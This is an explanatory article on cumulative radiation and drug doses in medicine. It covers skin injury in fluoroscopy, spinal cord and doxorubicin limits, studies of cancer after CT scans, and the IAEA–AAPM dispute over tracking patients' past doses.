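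### Skin dose in X-ray-guided procedures

A cardiologist who opens a blocked artery steers the wire by fluoroscopy, which is live X-ray video. In a long procedure, the beam may enter through the same patch of skin for an hour or more. Fisher, Applegate and colleagues (2022), in *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 12.a*, give the usual reactions to a single dose on the trunk, neck or arms:

| Dose to one patch of skin | Typical reaction |
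|---|---|
| Under 2 Gy | None |
| 2 to 5 Gy | Brief redness, temporary hair loss |
| 5 to 10 Gy | Redness and hair loss, partly permanent at higher doses |
| 10 to 15 Gy | Prolonged redness, possible peeling, permanent hair loss |
| Over 15 Gy | Peeling and ulcers that may not heal; surgery likely |

Skin cells that survive radiation usually repair themselves within a day, but the skin can take months to replace the cells that died. The AAPM explains that a second dose during those months can injure deeper tissue, because the outer layers no longer protect it properly. Several procedures can therefore burn a patient even though, according to *Accuracy of reference air kerma in estimating incident air kerma at skin*, the dose from each may be too small to cause injury alone.

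Suppose a patient receives 2 Gy to one patch of skin and another 2 Gy to the same patch three weeks later. Either dose alone would cause brief redness at most, but together they total 4 Gy. *Guidelines for Patient Radiation Dose Management* (Stecker, Balter and colleagues, 2009) tells doctors to arrange follow-up at 3 Gy. If the second beam had entered through the patient's other side, neither patch would have received more than 2 Gy. The guidelines also advise doctors to vary the beam's angle during a long procedure, which spreads the dose over more skin.

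Many machines cannot show skin dose directly. They display air kerma, the energy that X-rays transfer to each kilogram of air, at a reference point near the patient's skin. Stecker and colleagues give a rough conversion:

peak skin dose ≈ 0.2 Gy + 0.51 × air kerma

An alternative threshold for follow-up, 5 Gy of air kerma, corresponds to about 2.8 Gy on the skin, though this estimate can be wrong by a factor of two or more. In brain procedures the beam tends to stay on the same part of the scalp, so Jaschke, Bartal and colleagues (2020) lower the air kerma threshold to 3 Gy in *Unintended and Accidental Exposures, Significant Dose Events and Trigger Levels*.

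During the procedure, staff tell the doctor when the skin dose reaches 2 Gy and again after every further 0.5 Gy. If the final dose exceeds 3 Gy, the doctor records it and gives the patient written instructions for checking the skin. The doctor does not have to stop at any of these levels. Fisher and colleagues say that radiation dose alone should rarely, if ever, end a procedure. If the doctor stops just before the catheter reaches its target, the patient has already taken most of the risk but does not get the benefit.

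The count also covers recent procedures. Once a patient reaches the first warning level, Stecker and colleagues generally add the dose from any procedure in the next 60 days. Jaschke and colleagues pay special attention to procedures on the same region in the previous three months, and AAPM considers it reasonable to look back two to three months. These windows roughly match the time skin needs to replace lost cells. Fisher and colleagues suggest splitting very complex procedures into sessions 8 to 10 weeks apart. These cut-offs are only approximate, because previously irradiated skin remains more vulnerable than other skin.

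Jaschke and colleagues want doctors to know a patient's cumulative dose before the next procedure so that they can try to avoid irradiating the same skin again. A high total can change how a doctor treats a patient without preventing the treatment. The UK Health Security Agency and the British Institute of Radiology accept this use of past dose, although they agree with AAPM that doctors should not use it to decide whether a patient has a scan. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. groups release statement on patient radiation exposure*, they make an exception for repeated high-dose procedures on one area over a short time, where doctors expect tissue reactions.

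Serious burns are rare. Stecker and colleagues estimate that one in every 10,000 to 100,000 procedures causes a major injury, but their estimate relies partly on reports to the American regulator, which probably miss some cases. Milder damage is much more common among patients with high doses. Jaschke and colleagues cite a study in which dermatologists systematically examined patients who had exceeded the follow-up thresholds and found chronic skin damage in about 20%. In some of them, the damage appeared more than two years after the procedure with no earlier reaction, so a check after a few weeks would have missed it.

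The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, used to treat a skin dose above 15 Gy to one area over six months to a year as a "sentinel event", a serious incident that requires review. AAPM objected because the label implied that the dose was unexpected and preventable, whereas some patients need that much radiation to survive. The Joint Commission now defines the event as fluoroscopy that causes permanent tissue injury. Vergara (2026) adds that the injury must have resulted from inappropriate use, in a post to a medical physics mailing list titled *TJC Fluoro skin dose standards*. Doctors still use a high total to decide which patients to check, but the total alone no longer counts as a sentinel event.

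### Organ limits in radiotherapy

Radiotherapists plan each treatment around dose limits for the healthy organs near the tumour. The limit for the spinal cord is among the most important, because radiation damage there can permanently paralyse the patient. *Radiation Dose–Volume Effects in the Spinal Cord* (Kirkpatrick, van der Kogel and Schultheiss, 2010) estimates that, for patients receiving 2 Gy a day, the risk of cord damage is 0.2% at a total of 50 Gy, 6% at 60 Gy and 50% at 69 Gy. Planners commonly keep the cord below 45 to 50 Gy.

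The same total dose does more harm to the spinal cord when it is given in a few large portions than in many small ones, so radiotherapists convert each course of treatment to its equivalent in 2 Gy portions before adding the doses together.

When a cancer returns near a stretch of spinal cord that has already received radiation, the earlier dose still counts, but not in full, because the cord partly recovers. If all of a 44 Gy first course counted, a 50 Gy limit would leave only 6 Gy, too little for most treatments. Ang and colleagues (2001) gave rhesus monkeys 44 Gy to the spinal cord and then a second course of 57 or 66 Gy one to three years later. Only 4 of the 45 monkeys that completed the observation period developed weakness, even though all had received more than 100 Gy in total. The researchers estimated that the cord had recovered from 76% of the first dose after one year and 85%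 after two. Using their most cautious model, they estimated 61%.

On the cautious figure, the first 44 Gy would count as about 17 Gy, leaving 33 Gy for the second course. The evidence in people is more limited. Kirkpatrick and his co-authors concluded that partial repair becomes evident about six months after treatment and increases over the next two years. Radiotherapists often assume less recovery than the monkeys showed, because overestimating it could paralyse a patient.

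Doctors sometimes deliberately exceed the usual dose limit for the spinal cord. A tumour pressing on the cord can itself cause paralysis, and a patient may reasonably accept a 5% risk of radiation damage to avoid that. The Joint Commission's standard for radiotherapy allows for such decisions. It treats a dose more than 25% above the planned dose as a sentinel event, so a high dose that the doctor planned does not count.

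### Doxorubicin and heart failure

Doxorubicin is effective against breast cancer and several other cancers, but it progressively damages the heart muscle. Doctors therefore add up every dose a patient has ever received, measured in milligrams per square metre of body surface (mg/m²).

*Congestive Heart Failure in Patients Treated with Doxorubicin* (Swain, Whaley and Ewer, 2003) combined the control groups of three trials in advanced breast and lung cancer. The 630 patients received 50 mg/m² of doxorubicin every three weeks, with no limit on the total dose. A cardiologist attributed heart failure to the drug in 32 of them. The table shows, for each total dose, how many patients were still in the analysis and how many had heart failure that followed that dose.

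| Total dose | Patients | Heart failure after that dose | Estimated cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mg/m² | 388 | 6 (1.5%) | 1.7% |
| 400 mg/m² | 131 | 4 (3.1%) | 4.7% |
| 450 mg/m² | 90 | 3 (3.3%) | 7.9% |
| 500 mg/m² | 71 | 6 (8.5%) | 15.7% |
| 550 mg/m² | 41 | 5 (12.2%) | 26.0% |
| 600 mg/m² | 23 | 2 (8.7%) | 32.4% |
| 650 mg/m² | 13 | 3 (23.1%) | 48.0% |
| 700 mg/m² | 7 | 0 | 48.0% |

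The third column approximates the additional risk from each dose. The eighth dose, which brought the total to 400 mg/m², carried a risk of about 3%, while the eleventh carried about 12%, although both doses were the same size.

The estimates at high total doses come from few patients. The standard error at 550 mg/m² is 5.4 percentage points, so the true incidence could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 37%. But other studies also find a steep rise. *Role of mitochondria in doxorubicin-mediated cardiotoxicity* cites research that put the risk at 4% below 500 mg/m² and 36% above 600 mg/m².

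Doctors had earlier relied on Von Hoff and colleagues' 1979 analysis of past records, which estimated the incidence at 3% for 400 mg/m², 7% for 550 and 18% for 700. That curve also steepens, but at higher doses. A limit based on it and set at a 7% risk would have been 550 mg/m². In the trials that Swain and colleagues analysed, the incidence at that dose was nearly four times as high, and it had already passed 7% by 450 mg/m². A cap can therefore be badly wrong even when everyone agrees that the harm accumulates.

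British product information for doxorubicin recommends a lifetime maximum of 450 to 550 mg/m², including doses of related drugs, and a lower maximum for some patients who have had chest radiotherapy. The American label instead lists the estimated risk of heart damage at several cumulative doses. It suggests considering dexrazoxane, a drug that protects the heart, for patients who have received 300 mg/m² and will continue treatment.

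Doctors count the dose partly because the usual heart test does not reliably show damage in time to stop the drug. Swain and colleagues tracked the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber expels with each beat. A fall of more than 30 percentage points was supposed to identify patients in danger. Of the 32 patients who developed heart failure, 21 had smaller falls during the trials, and many patients with similar falls never developed it.

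Stopping at the limit also carries a risk, because the replacement drug may work less well against the cancer. Doctors may knowingly exceed the limit when a tumour is still responding and the alternatives are poor, often adding dexrazoxane to reduce the risk to the heart. For a patient with advanced cancer, a 12% risk of heart failure may be better than letting the tumour grow. Among the 32 patients with heart failure, 20 died of cancer alone, five of cancer and heart failure together, and one of heart failure alone. Heart damage is a much greater loss for a patient whose early cancer is probably cured.

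After a cumulative dose of 400 mg/m², patients over 65 developed heart failure at about three times the rate of younger patients. A single maximum dose is therefore probably too high for many older patients and too low for some younger ones.

### Testing the comparison with other treatments

AAPM argues against dose limits for patients on the grounds that a scan's risk is the same whether it is the patient's first or fiftieth, and says this reasoning also applies to "all other medical interventions, such as pharmaceuticals or surgeries". Doxorubicin is a counterexample, because the eleventh dose is about four times as risky as the eighth. AAPM's position on past dose is also narrower than the quotation suggests, because it excludes skin injuries. *AAPM medical physics practice guideline 6.a* (Gress, Dickinson and colleagues, 2017) calls assessing the risk of skin injury the most appropriate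 use of cumulative dose estimates.

A weaker version of AAPM's claim is defensible. Doxorubicin's maximum is advice to doctors, who may exceed it for a good reason, whereas an employer may not exceed a worker's legal limit, however important the job is. AAPM's conclusion about CT also still holds despite the counterexample if the linear model is right, but it has to rest on evidence about radiation and cancer rather than on how doctors use drugs in general.

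The doxorubicin limit is compatible with judging each dose on its merits. Suppose that, for a typical patient, the benefit of another dose is worth a 5% risk of heart failure. On the figures above, a doctor who weighed each dose separately would stop at 450 mg/m², because the next dose carries a risk of 8.5%. A fixed limit of 450 mg/m² would give the same answer with less work. If the benefit to another patient were worth a 10% risk, the doctor would continue to 500 mg/m², and the limit would stop treatment one dose too early unless the doctor could override it.

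This shortcut works because the risk added by each further dose rises steeply enough to exceed the benefit at a similar cumulative dose for many patients. Under the linear model, the risk added by a CT scan doesn't depend on earlier scans, so a series of scans has no cumulative dose at which this happens.

A useful cap also needs a measure that tracks the harm. All of a patient's doxorubicin affects the same heart, and doctors can estimate the radiation dose to one patch of skin or one stretch of spinal cord. Cumulative effective dose is much less specific because it combines doses to different organs. Milligrams of doxorubicin are an imperfect measure too, since Von Hoff and colleagues found less heart failure when patients received the drug weekly instead of every three weeks.

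The running total should also reflect how the body recovers. Doctors count recent skin doses for a few months and discount old doses to the spinal cord, but they count doxorubicin for life because heart damage from it and related drugs can appear long after treatment. Swain and colleagues cite a trial of high doses of epirubicin, a related drug, in which the risk of heart failure rose from 11% after one year to 20% after five. A 60-day window would be useless for such drugs. A lifetime cap on skin dose, however, could deny a patient a heart procedure because of radiation from which the skin had largely recovered.

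## How many patients reach high doses, and what is known of their cancer risk

To count heavily scanned patients, researchers usually look for a cumulative effective dose of at least 100 mSv. Effective dose is imprecise, but they use it because it lets them add up scans of different parts of the body, and hospital software can often calculate it automatically. Nine or ten abdominal CT scans at the typical German dose of 11 mSv would bring a patient to 100 mSv.

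### What the 100 mSv mark means

ICRP rates the cancer risk as "moderate" above 100 mSv and as "negligible" to "low" at smaller doses. Vassileva and Holmberg (2021), in *Radiation protection perspective to recurrent medical imaging*, add that studies have found extra cancers above 100 mSv, and that in a patient with an effective dose of 100 mSv, some organs received at least that much.

The evidence of cancer risk is firmer above 100 mSv, but under the linear model the risk does not jump at that dose. That evidence comes mostly from atomic bomb survivors, who received their dose all at once, whereas most patients receive theirs in portions over months or years. In *Cumulative effective dose from recurrent CT examinations in Europe*, Frija, Damilakis and colleagues (2021) fear that people will treat 100 mSv as a constraint, and would prefer an approach based on the number of examinations.

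### Four counts of high-dose patients

Aaron Sodickson and colleagues published the first such count of a general patient population, and their figure is by far the highest of the four below. According to the trade magazine ITN (2009), they searched the previous 22 years of records for 31,462 adults who had a CT scan in 2007 at Brigham and Women's Hospital or the Dana-Farber Cancer Center in Boston. A third had undergone at least five scans, and 5% had undergone more than 22.

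Later studies covered many more patients over shorter periods. *Patients undergoing recurrent CT scans* (Rehani, Yang and colleagues, 2020) used dose-monitoring systems covering 324 hospitals, most of them American. Frija and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 605 health professionals in Europe, but only 18 institutions supplied a count. *European multicenter study on recurrent imaging practice in computed tomography* (Brambilla, Vassileva and colleagues, 2026) collected data from 31 facilities in 18 countries.

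| Study | Patients | Period | Share at or above 100 mSv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodickson and colleagues | 31,462 | 22 years | 15% |
| Rehani and colleagues | 2.5 million | 1 to 5 years | 1.33% |
| Frija and colleagues | 1.2 million | 4 years | 0.5% (hospitals ranged from 0 to 2.72%) |
| Brambilla and colleagues | 711,749 | 1 year | 0.58% (0 to 2.6%) |
| Brambilla and colleagues | 711,749 | 3 years | 2.9% (0 to 8.6%) |

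The length of the period explains much of the difference. In a French national sample that Vassileva and Holmberg cite, 0.49% of patients reached 100 mSv within one year, 1.44% within three and 2.25% within six.

The share of patients found to reach high doses also depends on who is counted. Brambilla and colleagues' figure of 2.9% covers only people who had a scan in the middle year of the three. Among everyone scanned at any time in the three years, the share was 1.3%. They call the lower figure an underestimate because it includes people whose first scan came near the end of the period, but counting only the middle year's patients over-represents people who are scanned often. If a hospital scanned ten people every year and 90 others once each, spread evenly over three years, the frequent patients would be 10% of everyone scanned in the three years but 25% of those scanned in the middle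 year. Sodickson's sample has the same bias because it consists of people who had a scan in 2007, and some of them came from a cancer centre.

The dose per scan also differs. Frija and colleagues found that American reference levels were 30 to 500% higher than European ones for most of the examinations they compared. Studies estimate dose in different ways, too. Brambilla and colleagues made every facility use the same factors to convert scanner output into effective dose, while the earlier European survey asked hospitals for their own totals. Even the 2026 study probably misses some radiation, because it counted only CT and could not follow patients between hospitals.

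CT use continues to grow. Brambilla and colleagues cite a worldwide increase of 82% over a decade, and *CT Scans Are Causing Quite a Bit of Cancer, Doctors Find* (Landymore, 2025) reports a 30% rise in the United States since 2009. The average facility in the European study performed 8% more scans in 2024 than in 2022, and the share of patients receiving 100 mSv within a year rose from 0.53% to 0.67%. But *Recurrent CT imaging and strategies for patient radiation protection* (Jreije, Krynke and Gricienė, 2026) found that the share at a Vilnius hospital stayed at about 2% over the same two years, although the hospital performed 15% more scans.

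### Who the high-dose patients are

Brambilla, Vassileva and colleagues think another 0.9 million patients worldwide probably reach 100 mSv every year (*Multinational data on cumulative radiation exposure of patients from recurrent radiological procedures*, 2020). Vassileva and Holmberg estimate that about one in five of them, or roughly 180,000, is under 50.

Many of these patients have cancer. In Frija and colleagues' survey of 3,405 high-dose adults, 58% had cancer, 21% had injuries and 14% had a chronic disease. Vassileva and Holmberg report that only about 10% of 8,952 high-dose patients at one American academic hospital had a condition other than cancer. In Vilnius, cancer accounted for just 38% of patients above 200 mSv, followed by pancreatitis at 14% and lung clots at 11%. These differences affect how worrying the totals are, because a cancer that might appear in twenty years matters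 most to patients likely to survive their present illness.

With some illnesses, most patients receive high doses. Vassileva and Holmberg cite a group of patients who had an aortic aneurysm repaired through a catheter, 93% of whom exceeded 100 mSv within about two years. Among dialysis patients, 16% exceeded that dose within three years.

Patients can reach a high total dose in only a few examinations. Some patients in Rehani and colleagues' study reached 100 mSv in a single day, and 68% of the high-dose patients in Vilnius did so with fewer than five examinations. One examination can include several passes through the scanner, each of which adds to the dose.

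None of the hospitals that answered Frija and colleagues' question about children reported a child at or above 100 mSv. However, some children with certain diseases do exceed that dose. In two small studies of children with lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, 21 of 78 and 24 of 29 had exceeded it.

### Reverse causation

A scan can appear to cause a cancer that was already there, an error known as reverse causation. For example, a child with an undiagnosed brain tumour may have headaches that lead a doctor to order a head CT, and a surgeon may confirm the tumour two months later. Because of such cases, researchers who simply compared scanned children with unscanned ones would find more brain tumours among the scanned even if CT were harmless.

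Researchers reduce the problem with a lag, which means ignoring any radiation a patient received shortly before diagnosis. With a two-year lag, the January scan would not count. A longer lag removes more of the bias but also removes any cancers that radiation caused quickly.

A lag works less well for slow-growing tumours, which can cause symptoms for years before diagnosis. It also cannot correct for a lasting condition that leads to both scans and cancer. Children with Down syndrome, for example, have a higher risk of leukaemia and often need more medical care, so researchers may have to analyse them separately.

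### Cancers observed in scanned children

The European EPI-CT project combined records from 276 hospitals in nine countries. AuntMinnie's *CT radiation exposure increases brain cancer risk in children* describes the project's brain cancer study of 658,752 people who had a CT scan before age 22, between 1977 and 2014. The researchers excluded anyone who developed cancer within five years of the first scan, which guards against reverse causation more strictly than a two-year lag.

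Health Imaging's *New cancer risk analysis prompts experts to call for 'careful justification'* reports that 165 of these people later developed brain cancer. Their average brain dose was 76 milligray, compared with 47 for the whole group, and the risk rose linearly with dose. Everyone in the study had undergone CT, so the researchers compared patients who received larger doses with those who received smaller ones, rather than with healthy children. The main weaknesses are that few cancers occurred and that the researchers had to reconstruct doses from old scanner settings.

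EPI-CT also found a link with blood cancers. The excess relative risk was 1.96 per 100 milligray to the bone marrow, which means that a dose of 100 milligray nearly triples the usual risk.

Smith-Bindman, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Imaging and Pediatric and Adolescent Hematologic Cancer Risk*, found a similar excess of 2.54 per 100 milligray in North America (95% confidence interval 1.70 to 3.51). They followed 3.7 million children born between 1996 and 2016, including those never scanned. Of these children, 2,961 developed blood cancers, according to HealthDay's *radiation exposure from medical imaging linked to hematologic cancer risk in children* (2025).

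Children who received at least 30 milligray had about 26 extra blood cancers per 10,000 by age 21, or 1 in 390. A single head or neck CT delivers 13.7 milligray on average, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Links Pediatric Medical Imaging to Small but Measurable Increase*, so three such scans would exceed 30 milligray. The researchers attributed 10.1% of blood cancers to imaging, with an interval of 5.8 to 14.2%. They used lags of six months and two years, according to gutsandgrowth's *Medical Imaging of Children/Adolescents and Risk of Cancer (2025)*. The main weakness is that children who have scans differ from those who do not, in ways that a lag may not account for.

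### The 2026 study of childhood brain tumours

In November 2026, Diana Miglioretti and colleagues published a study of brain and other central nervous system cancers in *JAMA*, also based on more than 3.7 million North American children. *Риск педиатрического рака центральной нервной системы повысился после лучевых исследований* (Лищук, 2026) reports 1,536 malignant tumours during a median follow-up of 12.3 years. The researchers used a two-year lag and again attributed 10.1% of the cancers to imaging. They estimated one extra tumour by age 21 for every 1,266 head CT scans.

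Their excess relative risk was 1.27 per 100 milligray. The last column below applies that slope to the midpoint of each dose band.

| Cumulative dose | Observed risk relative to unexposed children | Risk predicted by the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 mGy | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| 5 to 50 mGy | 1.86 | 1.35 |
| 50 to 75 mGy | 2.30 | 1.79 |
| 75 to 100 mGy | 2.02 | 2.11 |
| 100 to 150 mGy | 2.81 | 2.59 |

The slope fits well at the higher doses but not at the lowest. At that slope, a dose of 3 milligray should raise the risk by about 4%, but children in the lowest band had a risk 71% higher than unexposed children. Chance could explain part of the gap if there were few tumours in this band. It is more likely that children who had any head imaging already had a higher chance of having a tumour, and that the two-year lag did not fully correct for this.

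If so, radiation's true effect is probably smaller than the headline figures. Compared with children who received 1 to 5 milligray, those who received 100 to 150 had about 1.6 times the risk, not 2.8 times. The risk still rises with dose, which is evidence of a real effect, but the share of tumours due to imaging may be well below one in ten.

The blood cancer study shows the same pattern to a lesser degree. UCSF's *Study Assesses Cancers in Children Exposed to Medical Imaging* (2025) reports a 1.8-fold risk after one or two head CTs, whereas the study's slope predicts a 1.35- to 1.7-fold risk.

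### Pooled studies of repeated scans

*Factors Associated With CT Scan Repetition in Pediatrics* (Al-Shangeeti, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) pooled earlier research to see whether cancer risk rises with the number of scans. Children who had two or more scans had 2.51 times the normal risk of cancer. Those who had one had 1.07 times the normal risk, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

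This is weak evidence that repeated scanning is itself dangerous. Children who need several scans tend to be sicker than those who need one, so reverse causation is a particular concern. The pooled data also have problems. A single Australian study carries 95.1% of the weight in the main analysis of any CT exposure, and the unexposed group supposedly contains 1.78 billion participants, although the Australian study covered only about 11 million people.

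*Radiation safety and cancer risks in pediatric computed tomography*, a review of large cohorts, cites estimates of one extra cancer for every 500 to 2,000 childhood CT scans in selected scenarios, but warns against applying them to every examination.

### Adults scanned after an injury

Direct evidence for adults is much scarcer. Yaw, Song and Ho (2026), in *Dose-related association between radiation exposure from computed tomography (CT) scans*, followed patients admitted to trauma hospitals in Western Australia between 2004 and 2020. Doctors scanned these patients for their injuries, not for symptoms that cancer might have caused, which greatly reduces the risk of reverse causation.

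Of the 2,662 patients in the main analysis, 91 developed cancer and 21 died of it. The rate of new cancers rose by 8% (95% confidence interval 1 to 16%) for each additional 1,000 mGy·cm of dose-length product, which is the scanner's output multiplied by the length of body scanned. The association was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used effective dose, which they had for only about half of the patients.

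The main weakness is that the researchers had smoking records for only 17% of the eligible patients. Among those patients, smokers appeared to have fewer cancers than non-smokers, which could be chance but suggests that the records are poor. When the researchers filled in the missing data statistically, the link between high doses and cancer persisted among all 15,352 patients.

The effect also seems too large to be due to radiation alone. For scans of the trunk, 1,000 mGy·cm corresponds to about 15 mSv. At ICRP's nominal risk, that dose would raise a 20% lifetime risk of dying of cancer by a relative 0.4% or so, whereas cancer deaths in this group rose by 17%. The median follow-up was under six years, but radiation-induced solid tumours take at least five to ten years to appear.

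### Projected cancers

The best-known figure on CT and cancer is a 2025 model projection by Smith-Bindman and colleagues, who estimated that the 93 million CT scans performed in the United States in 2023 would eventually cause about 103,000 cancers. Landymore reports that they estimated the organ doses from each type of scan and applied a risk model that accounted for patients' age and sex. The researchers concluded that CT could eventually cause about 5% of American cancers if current practice continued.

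The projection is about one cancer for every 900 scans. For children, it is 9,700 cancers from 2.5 million scans, or about one for every 260. Nobody has observed these cancers, and most would appear years from now, indistinguishable from millions of others. The projection's accuracy depends on its risk model, which relies largely on extrapolation from higher doses.

Sodickson and colleagues made a similar projection for individual patients, based on each patient's scan history, age and sex. They estimated that 7% of their sample had gained more than one percentage point of lifetime cancer risk from past CT, and that the top 1% had gained between 2.7 and 12 points.

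In July 2025, Cynthia McCollough, who directs a CT research centre at the Mayo Clinic, and her co-authors objected that the American projection gives CT patients the same lifetime cancer risk as healthy people, according to *New Study Finds Association Between Medical Imaging On Children And Cancer Risk*. Many patients are old or seriously ill and will die before a radiation-induced cancer could appear. The projection of 103,000 is therefore probably too high, but the objection applies much less to children, most of whom have decades to live.

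Both sides have commercial ties. McCollough has a research grant from Siemens Healthineers, which makes CT scanners, and Smith-Bindman has disclosed a relationship with Alara Imaging, according to Awesome Capital's *medical imaging linked to blood cancers* (2025).

### Whether there is any risk below 100 mSv

Some critics go further and argue that the risk below 100 mSv is either too small to detect or absent. The claim about detection is largely right for adults. Suppose one scan adds 0.1 percentage points to a lifetime cancer risk of 42%, the American baseline in Sodickson's study. To have a good chance of detecting that increase, researchers would need to follow nearly four million scanned people and as many unscanned people for life. Even then, a small difference in smoking between the groups could hide the effect or create a false one.

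An effect too small to detect may still exist. The main argument against it is that cells can repair damage from low doses. *Solar ultraviolet radiation exposure* notes that childhood brain tumour rates have been generally stable in many countries, and critics can point out that this is despite the growth of CT. But if imaging causes a tenth of these tumours or fewer, its growth would have raised the rate only slightly over several decades, and changes in diagnosis could hide that rise.

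The studies of children are harder for the critics to dismiss. Brain tumours and leukaemia are rare in childhood, so a few extra cases make a large relative difference. EPI-CT found that risk rose with dose even among people who had all had scans, after excluding the first five years. Reverse causation may inflate the estimates, but it is unlikely to explain the whole trend. These studies make it likely that a few tens of milligray cause some cancers in children. They are much weaker evidence for any particular risk from a 10 mSv scan in a middle-aged adult.

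The 100 mSv mark is a poor way to identify the patients for whom the evidence of harm is strongest. A typical childhood head CT in Miglioretti's study delivered 66 milligray to the brain. Its effective dose would be only a few millisieverts, because effective dose gives the brain a weight of 0.01. A child could have several such scans and remain far below 100 mSv.

### What the risk implies for the next scan

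If CT causes even half as many childhood brain tumours as Miglioretti and colleagues estimate, doctors have a stronger reason to refuse a head scan that is unlikely to help. The researchers recommend weighing risks and benefits carefully and optimising the dose when a scan is needed, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Kinder und Jugendliche* (2026). This advice applies equally to every scan, regardless of how many the child has already had.

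If each scan adds the same risk, the total will be higher after five scans than after one. Refusing a scan because of past dose would be justified only if studies showed that later scans add more risk than earlier ones, and so far they have not. In EPI-CT, brain cancer risk rose in a straight line with dose. Researchers also tested for a curve in a cohort that Al-Shangeeti and colleagues describe, and found no sign of one. These tests could miss a modest curve, because few children receive high doses.

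Sodickson nevertheless recommended a higher threshold for scanning patients who have already had many CTs, particularly if many of those scans found nothing. The clear scans are a good reason for caution, but present evidence does not support using the accumulated dose as a reason.

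## The dispute over tracking each patient's dose

Many hospitals have software that adds up the dose from a patient's scans, and specialists have argued for years about who should see the total and what they should do with it. They disagree about whether a doctor deciding on the next scan should consider the dose from earlier ones, but neither side proposes a cap.

### From insurers' notices to rival statements

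American insurers were among the first to act on cumulative dose. Around 2007, NIA/Magellan, a company that reviews imaging requests for health plans, introduced a programme covering about 15 million people. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Initiatives flag patients with excess imaging dose*, the company assigned an approximate dose to each billing code and used insurance claims to add up each patient's doses. If the total exceeded 50 mSv (roughly five abdominal CTs) within a year, the company paused its approval process, notified the doctor who ordered the scan and offered to discuss the case.

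Anthem's insurance plan in New Hampshire adapted the programme to count scans instead. It flagged patients who had more than five CT studies of the neck, chest, abdomen or pelvis, and focused on those under 40. Its medical director, Elizabeth Malko, said dose thresholds were controversial and would distract from the excessive scanning. Neither programme included cancer patients.

Some critics distrusted the insurers' motives. American Imaging Management (AIM), a subsidiary of the insurer WellPoint that health plans hired to limit imaging, put radiation estimates for common scans on a public website. Berry (2008), in *New Web site on imaging safety draws criticism*, reports that critics doubted safety was the company's only concern and feared patients would avoid tests. AIM also planned to flag patients with high exposure, but said it would only inform their doctors, according to Diagnostic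 Imaging's *utilization management firm pitches patients dose concerns*. For a bone density CT that delivered 0.01 mSv, less than two days of natural background radiation, the website recommended a different test as cheaper and safer, though at so low a dose the difference in cost surely mattered more.

In 2009 the IAEA began its Smart Card project to develop ways of tracking patients' exposure, first within hospitals or countries and eventually worldwide. Six other organisations, including the World Health Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration, later joined the IAEA's *Joint Position Statement on the IAEA Patient Radiation Exposure Tracking*. They agreed that tracking was useful and asked governments to consider providing for it in national rules. They listed benefits including fewer duplicate tests, better research and less unnecessary radiation.

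Some hospitals tracked doses on their own. Intermountain Healthcare, a Utah-based group of 22 hospitals, began compiling cumulative doses from about 220,000 higher-dose procedures a year and showing the totals to doctors and patients (Imaging Technology News, 2013).

The current dispute grew out of two IAEA meetings, in March 2019 and October 2020, about patients who accumulate doses of 100 mSv or more. Participants at the first meeting recommended that dose software include alert values for cumulative exposure, with precautions against misuse. At the second, some participants feared that doctors or patients would misread the totals and refuse justified scans. The IAEA summary of that meeting nevertheless concluded that dose information from all of a patient's previous procedures "needs to be made available".

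The IAEA's *Joint Position Statement and Call for Action for Strengthening Radiation Protection*, which eight organisations joined in May 2021, softened that conclusion. It recommends that doctors weigh the benefits and risks of a whole series of scans when they can foresee one. It also calls for clinical and dose information from earlier procedures to be available "insofar as possible and reasonable", but drops the alert values. One of the signatories, DITTA, is a trade association for makers of imaging equipment and software, who could profit from the statement's calls for more dose monitoring and lower-dose scanners.

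Three American bodies replied in August 2021: AAPM, the American College of Radiology and the Health Physics Society, whose members work in radiation safety. Their statement, published by AAPM (2021), says that doctors should decide whether to scan a patient on clinical grounds, including the results of earlier scans, "and not on the dose from prior imaging-related radiation exposures". It makes exceptions for research and for organ doses that might injure tissue, such as the skin or the lens of the eye. The Radiological Society of North America and four other organisations endorsed it. The American College of Radiology warned in *Disputed EHR Dose Levels Could Keep Patients From Getting Necessary Imaging Exams* (2021) that the doses in electronic health records were not standardised and should not lead anyone to deny a necessary scan.

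Two British organisations largely sided with the Americans in the joint statement that BIR (2023) issued with the UK Health Security Agency.

In February 2023, the IAEA brought together specialists from both sides of the dispute. They published their conclusions in *Recurrent medical imaging exposures for the care of patients* (Frush, Vassileva and colleagues, 2024). The panel reports that it reconciled the two perspectives. In its recommendations, it stresses "patient agency", the patient's own part in decisions, and the "provider-patient covenant", the trust between patients and those who treat them. These principles support answering a patient who asks about her past dose, but they do not by themselves determine whether that dose should affect her next scan.

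The American position did not soften. In 2024, two members of the panel, Mahadevappa Mahesh and Ehsan Samei, helped revise AAPM's answers for health professionals, which still call it "inappropriate" to use cumulative effective dose when evaluating the need for a new scan.

The American statement is due to lapse on 31 December 2026. AAPM's list of position statements still gave that date in July 2026, and the association does not appear to have renewed it since. The date may matter little in practice, because the same list still included one statement due to lapse at the end of 2024 and another at the end of 2025, and AAPM seems to have extended others.

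International guidance is also due for revision. In December 2025, an IAEA conference in Vienna endorsed developing "Bonn+", an update to the Bonn Call for Action, a set of priorities for radiation protection in medicine that followed a 2012 conference. *Report from IAEA Radiation Protection in Medicine*, published by the European radiotherapy society ESTRO, gives an expected timeline of 12 to 18 months for the new text. Participants wanted it to include a more individualised approach to protection and better communication with patients. Either aim could support giving patients their dose histories, but the conference did not settle how doctors should use them.

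### Where the two sides disagree

| Issue | IAEA and co-signatories | AAPM and co-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on a patient's total dose | Do not propose one | Reject it |
| Earlier images and reports | Use them | Use them |
| Dose records for improving scanner settings | Use them | Use them |
| Total dose from a series that has not begun | Weigh it against the benefits | State no position |
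| Dose from past scans when deciding on the next | Make it available where possible and reasonable | Do not use it |

The real conflict is in the last row. In a single passage, the IAEA and its co-signatories recommend both making past doses available and planning a whole series of scans. The second recommendation does not support the first, because doctors can still avoid the dose from a series that has not begun, but not the dose from completed scans.

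The signatories do not explain how a doctor should use a patient's past total dose. They ask clinical specialists to help ensure that a patient's radiation history is "necessary, relevant, available, transferrable between facilities, and practical". So the IAEA's position is more tentative than its critics sometimes suggest.

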